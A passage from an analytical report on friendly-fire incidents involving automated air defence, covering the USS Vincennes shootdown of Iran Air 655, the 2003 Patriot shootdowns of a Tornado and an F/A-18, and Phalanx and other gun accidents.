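Fogarty had argued that the tracks were not mixed up, because the data link never carried two aircraft under the number 4131. That does not address Rogers's explanation, which depends on the reuse of 4474. Fogarty's own timeline confirms that reuse. It shows Manchester transmitting 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft, and an operator on Vincennes selecting that track for five seconds at about 10:22. The readout for the distant jet was 110 miles, 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

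Dotterway plotted the recorded data and concluded that two aircraft were involved. The correlation between distance and height was weak (−0.293) when she included the reading for 4474, but almost a perfect straight line (−0.997) when she left it out. This shows that the reading belonged to a different aircraft, as its position already did, but it cannot show that the reading ever reached Rogers.

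The crew's memories of speed are stronger evidence. Two people recalled the supposed attacker flying at 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's recorded speed of 448, whereas the airliner never exceeded about 385.

The timing fits the number mix-up less well. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator had selected it, so it was probably gone when the coordinator began his repeated reports of a descent at around 10:23:45. No recording of the internal voice circuit exists to confirm that Rogers asked the question. A mix-up over numbers could have started the belief in a fast, descending aircraft, and confusion between miles and feet could have kept it going, but the surviving evidence does not settle whether they did.

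### The radio challenges

The American ships called the aircraft on two distress frequencies, one military and one civil. Fogarty's summary gives five calls on the military frequency and four on the civil one. The American pleadings in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000), which draw on the ICAO report, give seven and four.

ICAO found that the airliner could not receive the seven military calls because it had no radio for that frequency. The briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had already warned that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency and told crews to use the civil one. Vincennes also addressed several of the military calls to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14".

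Iran argued that the four civil calls had never taken place or that nobody could have understood them. According to the American account in the International Court of Justice volume, ICAO confirmed the calls from American records and those of a British ship, HMS Beaver. ICAO also concluded that the airliner's crew should have recognised the last call as meant for them. That call came from Sides at 10:23:25, 40 seconds before Rogers turned the key, and included the aircraft's transponder code.

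The American lawyers did not make the same claim about the first three calls, and Fogarty agreed that the standard warnings were ambiguous. The warnings gave details such as course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, so a pilot on an ordinary airline route had little reason to think they were meant for him.

Nobody knows why Flight 655 did not answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. The American lawyers saw no practical reason why the crew could not have listened. The aircraft had two radios, a 1986 Iran Air notice required crews to monitor the frequency at all times, and the crew was not talking to controllers during the last two calls. ICAO found that the notice was in the crew's briefing material.

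The crew of Vincennes could not easily ask air traffic controllers about the aircraft either. Each American ship in the Gulf had only one radio for civil frequencies. Crews kept it on the distress channel, and retuning it could take an hour or more.

The American ships' crews also had little experience with airliners. Of the 150 challenges they issued in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Following a ship's instructions could also endanger an airliner. On 8 June a British Airways flight turned as USS Halyburton had directed and nearly collided with another civil aircraft.

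### Was the decision to fire reasonable?

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. He still concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. Crist and Crowe endorsed the decision to fire.

They disagreed about how much the reports of a descent had mattered. Crist wrote that they had a direct bearing on the decision and that the last one may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that they had settled anything, because even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He instead listed problems that Rogers could neither control nor ignore:

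- The ship was in a gun battle.
- The aircraft had come from a military airfield.
- It was flying straight at the ship.
- It gave off no radar signals that would identify it.
- It did not answer.
- There was very little time.

The problem with this defence is that everything Crowe lists about the aircraft could be true of an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai whose pilot was not listening to the distress frequency. Flight 655 was inside its airway, which was 20 miles wide, and Rogers counted it as suspicious partly because it was three or four miles from the centre line. If the false code and the false descent made no difference, then the Navy's procedures exposed any such flight to attack while a battle was going on below. Fogarty came close to saying so when he wrote that ships could consider any approaching aircraft a threat unless somebody could see that it was harmless.

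Crowe put the main blame on Iran, arguing that its gunboats had started the fighting and its authorities had let an airliner take off and fly into it. Fogarty wrote only that Iran must share the responsibility. ICAO's findings support part of this criticism. Iran's military had a "red alert" procedure for warning air traffic controllers about fighting and had sometimes used it to recall aircraft in flight, but did not use it that day.

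The report also describes weaknesses in how Vincennes organised its control room. Rogers had brought in an experienced officer to advise him on the air battle, but that officer also had to handle radio traffic with the task force commander. The change left the anti-air warfare coordinator, who would normally have checked the air picture, as little more than a console operator. He had not completed his formal qualification, and in the last minute or so before launch he repeatedly pressed buttons that the system rejected with a message to select a weapon. The main internal voice circuit was so crowded that its quality suffered, and the crew had to switch between two channels.

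Crist had given one officer an administrative censure. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, in a paragraph that appears in another released copy of the Department of Defense report but is missing from the fuller version. He argued that the officer's performance was not culpable, and that a letter meant to be private could not serve its purpose after so much publicity. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the censure.

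After he and Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the Aegis control room, Crowe concluded that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He asked the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which was left to people.

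### What the crew of USS Sides thought

USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. At least one man on Sides took it for an airliner carrying pilgrims, and another recalled growing excitement and yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft. A third witness thought the plane posed no threat even if it was an F-14. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and emitting no radar signals, and he turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

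These judgements show that a crew with similar data could reach the right conclusion. The comparison is not quite fair to Vincennes, since Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying towards Sides. Sides had also briefly aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft. The officer in charge of Sides's weapons did not remember hearing that the aircraft might be a pilgrim flight, so even aboard Sides, few people may have heard the correct identification.

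### The first reports and Iranian waters

Vincennes reported at 10:49 that it had shot down an F-14. More than nine hours after the attack, a message from the ship still described the target as an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots with a Mode 2 code. By then the task force knew that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. Pentagon officials publicly repeated that the aircraft had been descending at high speed, and added that it had been outside its air corridor. All three claims were wrong. The Navy's data laboratory did not receive the tapes until 6 July, and its analysis contradicted the crew's account.

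A second objection was that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, as Fogarty found. The United States replied in its pleadings to the International Court of Justice that its ships had been in international waters when the fighting began and that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters only to defend itself. It also cited a 1955 treaty that let either country's ships enter the other's waters when in distress.

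The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters only while they remained an imminent threat. The American defence therefore depends on whether the gunboats were still attacking. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off the pursuit until the boats turned towards his ships. Whether or not the pursuit was lawful, the battle helps to explain the mistake, because it occupied Rogers's attention and made an Iranian air attack seem likely.

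### The court case and the settlement

Iran first took the matter to ICAO. It asked the Council to condemn the United States, recognise the shootdown as an international crime and demand the withdrawal of foreign forces from the Gulf. ICAO later told the court that in March 1989 the Council had instead deplored the accidental destruction of the airliner as a result of "events and errors in identification of the aircraft".

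On 17 May 1989 Iran sued at the International Court of Justice under two aviation treaties. The Chicago Convention lets states appeal to the court against certain Council decisions. The Montreal Convention deals with unlawful acts against civil aircraft. Iran later added the 1955 treaty to its case.

The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction and did not answer the main case. It said that the Council had never made a decision that could be appealed, that the Montreal Convention covers crimes by individuals and not the acts of armed forces, and that Iran had not tried to negotiate. ICAO agreed that the Council had made no such decision. The Council had not followed the Chicago Convention's procedure for disputes because Iran's original request had not mentioned it.

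The United States had meanwhile offered compensation to the victims' families. Many families from outside Iran accepted, but Iran rejected the offer and, according to the American pleadings, prevented its citizens from taking the money.

The court never ruled on jurisdiction or on who was responsible. The two governments settled in February 1996, and the court removed the case from its list on the 22nd. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

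## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two coalition aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. The Patriot system reported an incoming missile where there was only a friendly jet, and the crews trusted these reports, as the Army had taught them to. The error began inside the system, unlike on USS Vincennes, where the computer had tracked the airliner correctly and the crew had misread it.

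The US Army had sent Patriot to the Gulf to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Up to 40 American firing units and 22 from four allied countries took part. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, so almost every aircraft on the batteries' screens was friendly.

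### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its crew were Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 02:48 local time on 23 March, at 17,938 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend, and killed both men instantly. British documents give the date as 22 March because they use GMT.

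The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, the symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The system queried the track by IFF and got no reply, and the crew fired.

The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry alongside the American investigations. The board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence published a six-page summary that lists eight contributory factors.

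| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles | They covered many types from around the world and should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have |
| Rules of engagement for such missiles | They were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system; they practised on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or false alarms |
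| Autonomous operation | The battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters and lacked the wider air picture |
| The battery's IFF procedures | The crew had not loaded the Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, most likely in the power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners might have chosen a different route if they had considered where the batteries were and where their missiles could reach |
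| Orders and instructions | The guidance for flying without IFF was misleading |

"Autonomous" here means the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traces how this one shortage weakened several safeguards. The battalion normally sends the IFF codes over a data link. Without the link, the crew had to get the Mode 1 codes another way and type them in. The link would also have carried identifications made by other units, such as radar aircraft. The radio relay was probably too slow for a crew who thought a missile was already heading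 for them. Only a Mode 4 reply could then have identified the Tornado to the battery.

The Mode 1 codes might not have saved the Tornado, although both the board and McCarthy treat their absence as a lost chance to do so. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, it would not have replied in Mode 1 either.

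The fault went unnoticed despite several checks. Before the engines started, the ground crew tested Mode 4, which worked, but did not test the other modes. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. McCarthy suggests that the unit's equipment may have failed, or that the unit never queried this aircraft. The navigator confirmed that the IFF switches were in the right positions. The coalition had procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but Main and Williams could not follow them because they did not know that theirs had failed.

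The board wrote that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the crew less than 10 seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Neither source explains its figure, and they may have counted from different points. A crew with practice in spotting false alarms could have watched the track for a while if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the label. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept approaching.

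US Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, gave a narrower explanation, blaming the failure of the Tornado's transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes, along with Patriot's criteria, doctrine, communications and IFF procedures. The British explanation is better because transponders sometimes fail, and an air defence system that shoots down a friendly aircraft whenever that happens is itself flawed.

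The board's summary does not support two claims from early reports that put more of the blame on the aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated the claims that the Tornado had missed its return corridor and carried a transponder that could not communicate with the air defences. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack.

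### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, which disabled the radar but hurt nobody. Within the previous two days, a Patriot crew had mistaken another aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with the battery, saw everything turn white. He and those around him thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack, according to a text in the AI Incident Database.

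Accounts differ on what the battery was doing. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system on automatic so they could take cover, and that it then misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. The Defense Science Board says only that the American aircraft attacked what its pilot believed to be an enemy missile system. A radar can lock on to an aircraft without the battery launching a missile, so it is unclear how close the F-16 came to being the second aircraft that Patriot shot down.

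The air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reported that "more than a few" other pilots had to manoeuvre hard, release chaff to confuse the radar, and call the airborne controllers to make a Patriot battery break its lock.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Near Karbala the jets passed over the Army's 3rd Infantry Division, which Patriot batteries were protecting as it advanced on Baghdad.

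Since the Tornado, commanders had added a safeguard, and it helped to cause the second shootdown. Hawley describes the sequence in *Patriot Wars*:

1. Commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but had them switch their launchers to standby. The system could then not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before any missile left.
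2. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was none. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.
3. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
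5. Near the expected meeting point, the PAC-3 interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile. It found White's F/A-18 instead.

In automatic mode, only the standby setting kept the batteries from firing, so an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. If this account is right, nobody in the chain of command deliberately decided to fire, unlike in the Tornado case, where a crew looked at a label and decided to act on it.

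Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004, 20 months after White's death. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which labelled the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile, and its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the unit they were guarding. Each report made the others seem more reliable, and the crews became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same missile.

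The newspaper then says that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which seems to contradict Hawley. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a news story, quotes the summary as saying that the command post ordered the battery only "to launch status". The battery then launched two missiles, and the crews had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". If the quotation is accurate, Central Command's version fits Hawley's quite well. The newspaper probably left out the distinction between ordering launch status and ordering a launch, which the tactical director also seems to have missed.

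### Where did the false missile come from?

The accounts also differ about what the radar had detected. Central Command described a misidentified aircraft, and Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Ten years later he instead described a false track, with no missile there, and an aircraft that was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the MIT physicist Theodore Postol offers an explanation that would allow both descriptions to be partly true. He argues that two Patriot radars could together create a false missile track. A radar works out an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If a second radar of the same type is operating nearby in the same mode, its pulse can bounce off the same aircraft and reach the first radar just after the first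 radar's own echo. The first radar may then mistake the second radar's pulse for an echo of its own from something farther away, and report both the real aircraft and a "ghost" beyond it.

In Postol's worked example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and a radar's range reading is half the round-trip distance, so the ghost appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. For some aircraft heights and distances between the radars, the ghost's apparent height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of an Al Samoud or Al Fatah, the short-range missiles that Iraq was firing. Software designed to detect such missiles could then classify the ghost as one.

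This would also help explain why the interceptor hit White's aircraft. Such a ghost lies on roughly the same line from the radar as the aircraft producing it, so a missile heading for the ghost could pass close to the aircraft.

Postol calls his explanation a guess, and he had to estimate where the batteries were. Soon after the shootdowns, he had instead suspected the way Patriot interpreted IFF signals. But other evidence also points to interference. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* says the command in charge of the Patriots reported that signals from the many electronic systems on the battlefield had interfered with one another, and that this could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Riggs saw something similar from inside a battery. His *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) describes screens showing incoming ballistic missiles that sometimes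 did not exist "at all in time and space" and sometimes were American aircraft.

None of this confirms that the interference came from another Patriot. If it did, the agreement between the two batteries near Karbala was weak evidence of a real target, because a second radar nearby would have been part of the cause. But the theory has a problem: each radar would place the false target along its own line of sight, so the two batteries' tracks should not have matched well if anybody compared their positions.

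The Tornado needs no ghost. The British board could explain that case by a real aircraft whose descent fitted criteria that were too broad.

### How the Army came to trust automatic fire

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was also worried about their "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again. Hawley's team at the laboratory read the Army's classified inquiry reports, interviewed people and watched crews train.

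Hawley's explanation starts with Patriot's design. The developers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the crews, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. They included an automatic mode because its logic was available from the Safeguard missile defence system and the mode might be useful in a Cold War emergency. Some in the Army wanted to make it the normal way to operate, but the Army was at first too cautious to do so.

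The Army also knew from operational tests that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix this, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test checked whether operators could. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and "engaged" friendly forces again in a simulation in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

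The early caution had given way after the 1991 Gulf War, which convinced the Army that automatic fire worked. Hawley describes the Army as "very full of itself" about Patriot afterwards.

That confidence rested on weak evidence. The Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted, but later reduced the number to 24. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional study, told the Los Angeles Times that the best evidence supported between zero and four intercepts. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia got the credit for the first Scud intercept on 18 January 1991, but most reports recognised only after the war that Patriots had been reacting to false targets that day.

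In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automating air defence and urged Patriot's developers and trainers to be careful with the automatic mode, but he writes that he "got nowhere". The Army instead shortened training and reduced the experience of its crews. It tended to put inexperienced people in the control station that fires the missiles and in the battalion command post above it. The inquiry reports criticised "rote drills" that taught soldiers to perform routines quickly but gave them little practice in judging whether a track made sense. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

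A briefing by the Army's Center for Lessons Learned, which Government Executive obtained in 2003, supports this part of the account. For 12 years, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley calls the result automation bias, and says the crews mostly did what the Army had taught them to do. He had a stake in this conclusion because he had predicted the problem. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But investigators with no such stake found many of the same weaknesses. Hawley's account explains why an accident was likely, but not why it happened to these batteries, since dozens of others had similar software and training and shot down no friendly aircraft.

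Trust in the label explains the Tornado shootdown well but only partly explains the F/A-18 case. It explains why nobody questioned the missile track, but the launch itself came from a misunderstanding about which mode the batteries were in, and a sceptical officer could have made the same mistake.

### Three shortfalls and nine intercepts

The Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but the published summary lists three shortfalls. According to the summary, there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong in each incident.

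Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. The Army's lessons-learned briefing mentions one reason for the poor performance, seen in earlier tests: too many units queried the aircraft's transponders at once and overloaded them.

The board also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a reliable air picture. The links for exchanging data and the means of matching tracks were "simply not there", though people tended to assume that the systems did both routinely. A Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest contact. The battery that shot down the Tornado reached its headquarters over a borrowed radio link.

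Finally, Patriot's displays, software and operating methods did not suit this war. The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it, which makes sense when dozens of missiles are arriving at once. But in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. The board wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes in software, displays and training.

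Patriot succeeded in those nine engagements, which covered every ballistic missile that threatened the areas it had orders to defend. None of the missiles did any damage. The board counts eight as certain intercepts, because enough other sensors observed them, and the ninth as probable. The older PAC-2 type of interceptor brought down seven of the missiles, and the PAC-3 brought down two.

The Iraqi missiles were easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight. But crews had little warning. According to the Arms Control Association, they had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the shortest-range type, the FROG-7.

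The nine also exclude many of the missiles Iraq fired. According to the same Army report, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriot did not engage 14 of them. Four were out of range, one exploded soon after launch, and at least three others may have been on harmless courses. The Army gave no official explanation for those three or for the remaining six. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles, which fly low and are easy to confuse with aircraft.

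American Patriot crews fired 11 times in the war, and two of those times (18 per cent) they fired at coalition aircraft. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* gives three times out of 12, but this seems to include the F-16, which no Patriot fired at.

This ratio is alarming, but it is a crude measure of how often the system erred because it leaves out the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and did not attack. Commanders probably cared more about how the danger to pilots compared with the danger to troops on the ground. A single missile that hits a crowded camp can kill far more people than the three who died in the two jets. But that does not justify the shootdowns, since nothing suggests that the nine intercepts depended on broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles or on an ambiguous order about launchers.

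After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that asking for permission often takes too long against a ballistic missile, so the change in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### Should the tactical director have stopped the missiles?

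The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. The board thought he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptors and should have done so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews did what they had trained to do, in units where commanders expected them to trust the system. He also doubts that they knew they had hit an F/A-18, because they had fired at what the system classified as a ballistic missile.

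The timing supports the tactical director. Navy officials told White's father that the pilot had reported two white flashes in his night-vision equipment as the missiles launched. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds, according to NBC News Clone. If that is right, the tactical director had less than 10 seconds to realise that the order had caused a launch, that the track was false, and that a friendly jet was in the way. It might be fairer to criticise him for the order itself, since he was responsible for knowing which mode his batteries were in. But the commanders who combined automatic mode with launchers on standby had made it easy for him to cause a launch by mistake.

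It is unclear whether the Army issued the reprimand. When Central Command released its findings in December 2004, a spokeswoman said that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, Dennis, an Air Force veteran who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

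## What has gone wrong when weapons fired without a human decision on each shot?

When a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the system was in automatic mode and apparently nobody had deliberately decided to fire. Some weapons normally work this way. The best known is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980 as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it can fire without further orders.

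Accounts of autonomous weapons going wrong often include three gun accidents, from 1991, 1996 and 2007. The weapon selected its own target only in the 1991 accident.

### How Phalanx works

Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun, two radars and a computer in a single mounting. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it is the only close-in weapon in service that carries out every step by itself, from searching for a target to checking that it has destroyed it. NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, gives the sequence, with distances in nautical miles:

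1. The search radar detects an object about 10 miles away. The software starts a track, compares it with stored threat criteria and gives it a priority.
2. At about five miles, the second radar locks on to the object.
3. At about two miles, the gun opens fire. Newer versions fire 75 rounds a second, which would empty the magazine in about 20 seconds.
4. The second radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until the two meet.
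5. The gun stops when the target disappears from the radar, or when it abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. Phalanx then turns to the next target, and can handle up to six at a time.

A missile at 300 metres a second would take about 50 seconds to fly from the edge of the search radar's range to where the gun opens fire, and another 12 to reach the ship. A faster missile would leave less time. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, Kunstmann (2025) describes these weapons as built to respond faster than humans can.

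The software requires the object to be approaching, to be able to hit the ship on its present course or by manoeuvring, and to be moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists much the same requirements, but it takes them from NavWeaps, so it does not independently confirm them.

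Phalanx classifies objects but does not identify them as friendly or hostile. It does not read identification friend or foe (IFF) replies, and SIPRI notes that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons. A friendly aircraft that flies low and fast towards the ship can qualify as a target.

The crew controls the gun mainly by deciding when to switch it to automatic. Manual mode works much like Patriot's semi-automatic mode, except that the operator fires the gun. Operators can also adjust the speed limits. Mechanical stops and software keep the gun from firing into its own ship. SIPRI says crews generally program air defence systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, so that the systems attack only in zones where it is safe. It says too little is public to compare different forces' rules, and it only assumes that close-in weapons normally run in automatic mode under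 supervision.

Designers can also limit the types of target a weapon can fire at. According to SIPRI, the land version of Phalanx fires only at incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also fire at small boats. SIPRI thinks this is because a wrong or stray shot is more likely to hurt bystanders on land.

Leaving the gun switched off is dangerous too. When an Iraqi jet attacked USS Stark in 1987, the frigate's Phalanx gun was on standby and did not fire at either of the two missiles that hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

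### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, three American warships and a British one were shelling Faylakah, an Iraqi-occupied island off Kuwait. An Iraqi shore battery fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, and the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw the missile away.

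The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles from Missouri, with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the bullets hit the battleship. According to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, most of them bounced off and left dents, but one pierced thin metal and passed through a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

This account comes from an official study of whether American troops had come into contact with depleted uranium, which some Phalanx ammunition contained, not from an accident investigation. The figure of four hits is an estimate by Missouri's former executive officer. The study's only explanation of the cause is that the gun "malfunctioned", "for some reason".

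Mistaking chaff for a missile is a misclassification, the kind of error chaff is designed to cause in an enemy's radar. But a chaff cloud drifts with the wind, so it should have been too slow to pass the minimum-speed test. Perhaps the radar measured the speed wrongly, somebody had set the limit too low, or the software had a fault, but nothing in the Pentagon's account favours one explanation over the others.

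The stops on Jarrett's gun protected Jarrett itself, but the limits failed to protect Missouri because the three tests took no account of what lay behind the target. NavWeaps gives one type of Phalanx round an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres and a maximum range of 5.5 kilometres. Missouri was probably well beyond the effective range and close to the maximum, which would explain why most of the bullets had too little energy left to get through the metal.

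A Phalanx had already killed an officer on another American ship in October 1989, when rounds from the gun on USS El Paso struck USS Iwo Jima during a gunnery exercise off Virginia. The gun had reportedly shot down its target, a drone, and then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. If so, the gun had found the right target but did not detect that it was no longer a threat, and another ship was again in the line of fire.

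Armies face a similar problem with active protection systems, which automatically fire at rockets and missiles approaching a tank. SIPRI reports that the United States pioneered these systems but had not fielded any by 2017, apparently because it worried about their very short reaction times and the danger to nearby civilians and friendly troops.

### The Japanese destroyer Yuugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx. Both crew members ejected, and the destroyer rescued them.

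An early report, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), quoted a Japanese navy official who suspected a mechanical problem. In October, Japan's Defense Agency found instead that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The agency also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake.

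According to NavWeaps, the gun was in manual control and its radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. The officer gave the order while the A-6 was still within the area the gun could attack.

The arrangement left little room for error. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an entry based on unofficial sources, puts the aircraft at 700 feet and 340 knots. It was towing a target two metres long and 18 centimetres wide, 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed, the target would have passed the same point a little over 30 seconds after the aircraft. The gunnery officer had to let the much larger aircraft pass before firing at the target.

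The radar misdirected the gun, but the main cause was an order given too early. Automatic mode would hardly have been safer, because the A-6 came first, was flying low towards the ship, and would probably have met all three criteria for a threat. In this exercise, the A-6's safety depended on an officer waiting for the right moment to give the order.

A similar failure had happened in 1967, when Bob Stoner, who wrote the NavWeaps article, was aboard USS Halsey Powell during a practice shoot. A gun-control radar locked on to the tow cable and began to track along it towards the aircraft. A shell cut the cable about halfway along, and the pilot called off the exercise. The operators had received warnings that this radar might do that.

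### The South African gun accident of 2007

The deadliest of the three accidents happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, an army training centre in South Africa's Northern Cape. During a live-fire exercise, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

Some early reports raised the possibility of a software fault because the gun could aim under computer control. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), published a week after the accident, had a headline asking whether a software glitch was to blame. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, had already described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), and his description makes a software fault unlikely.

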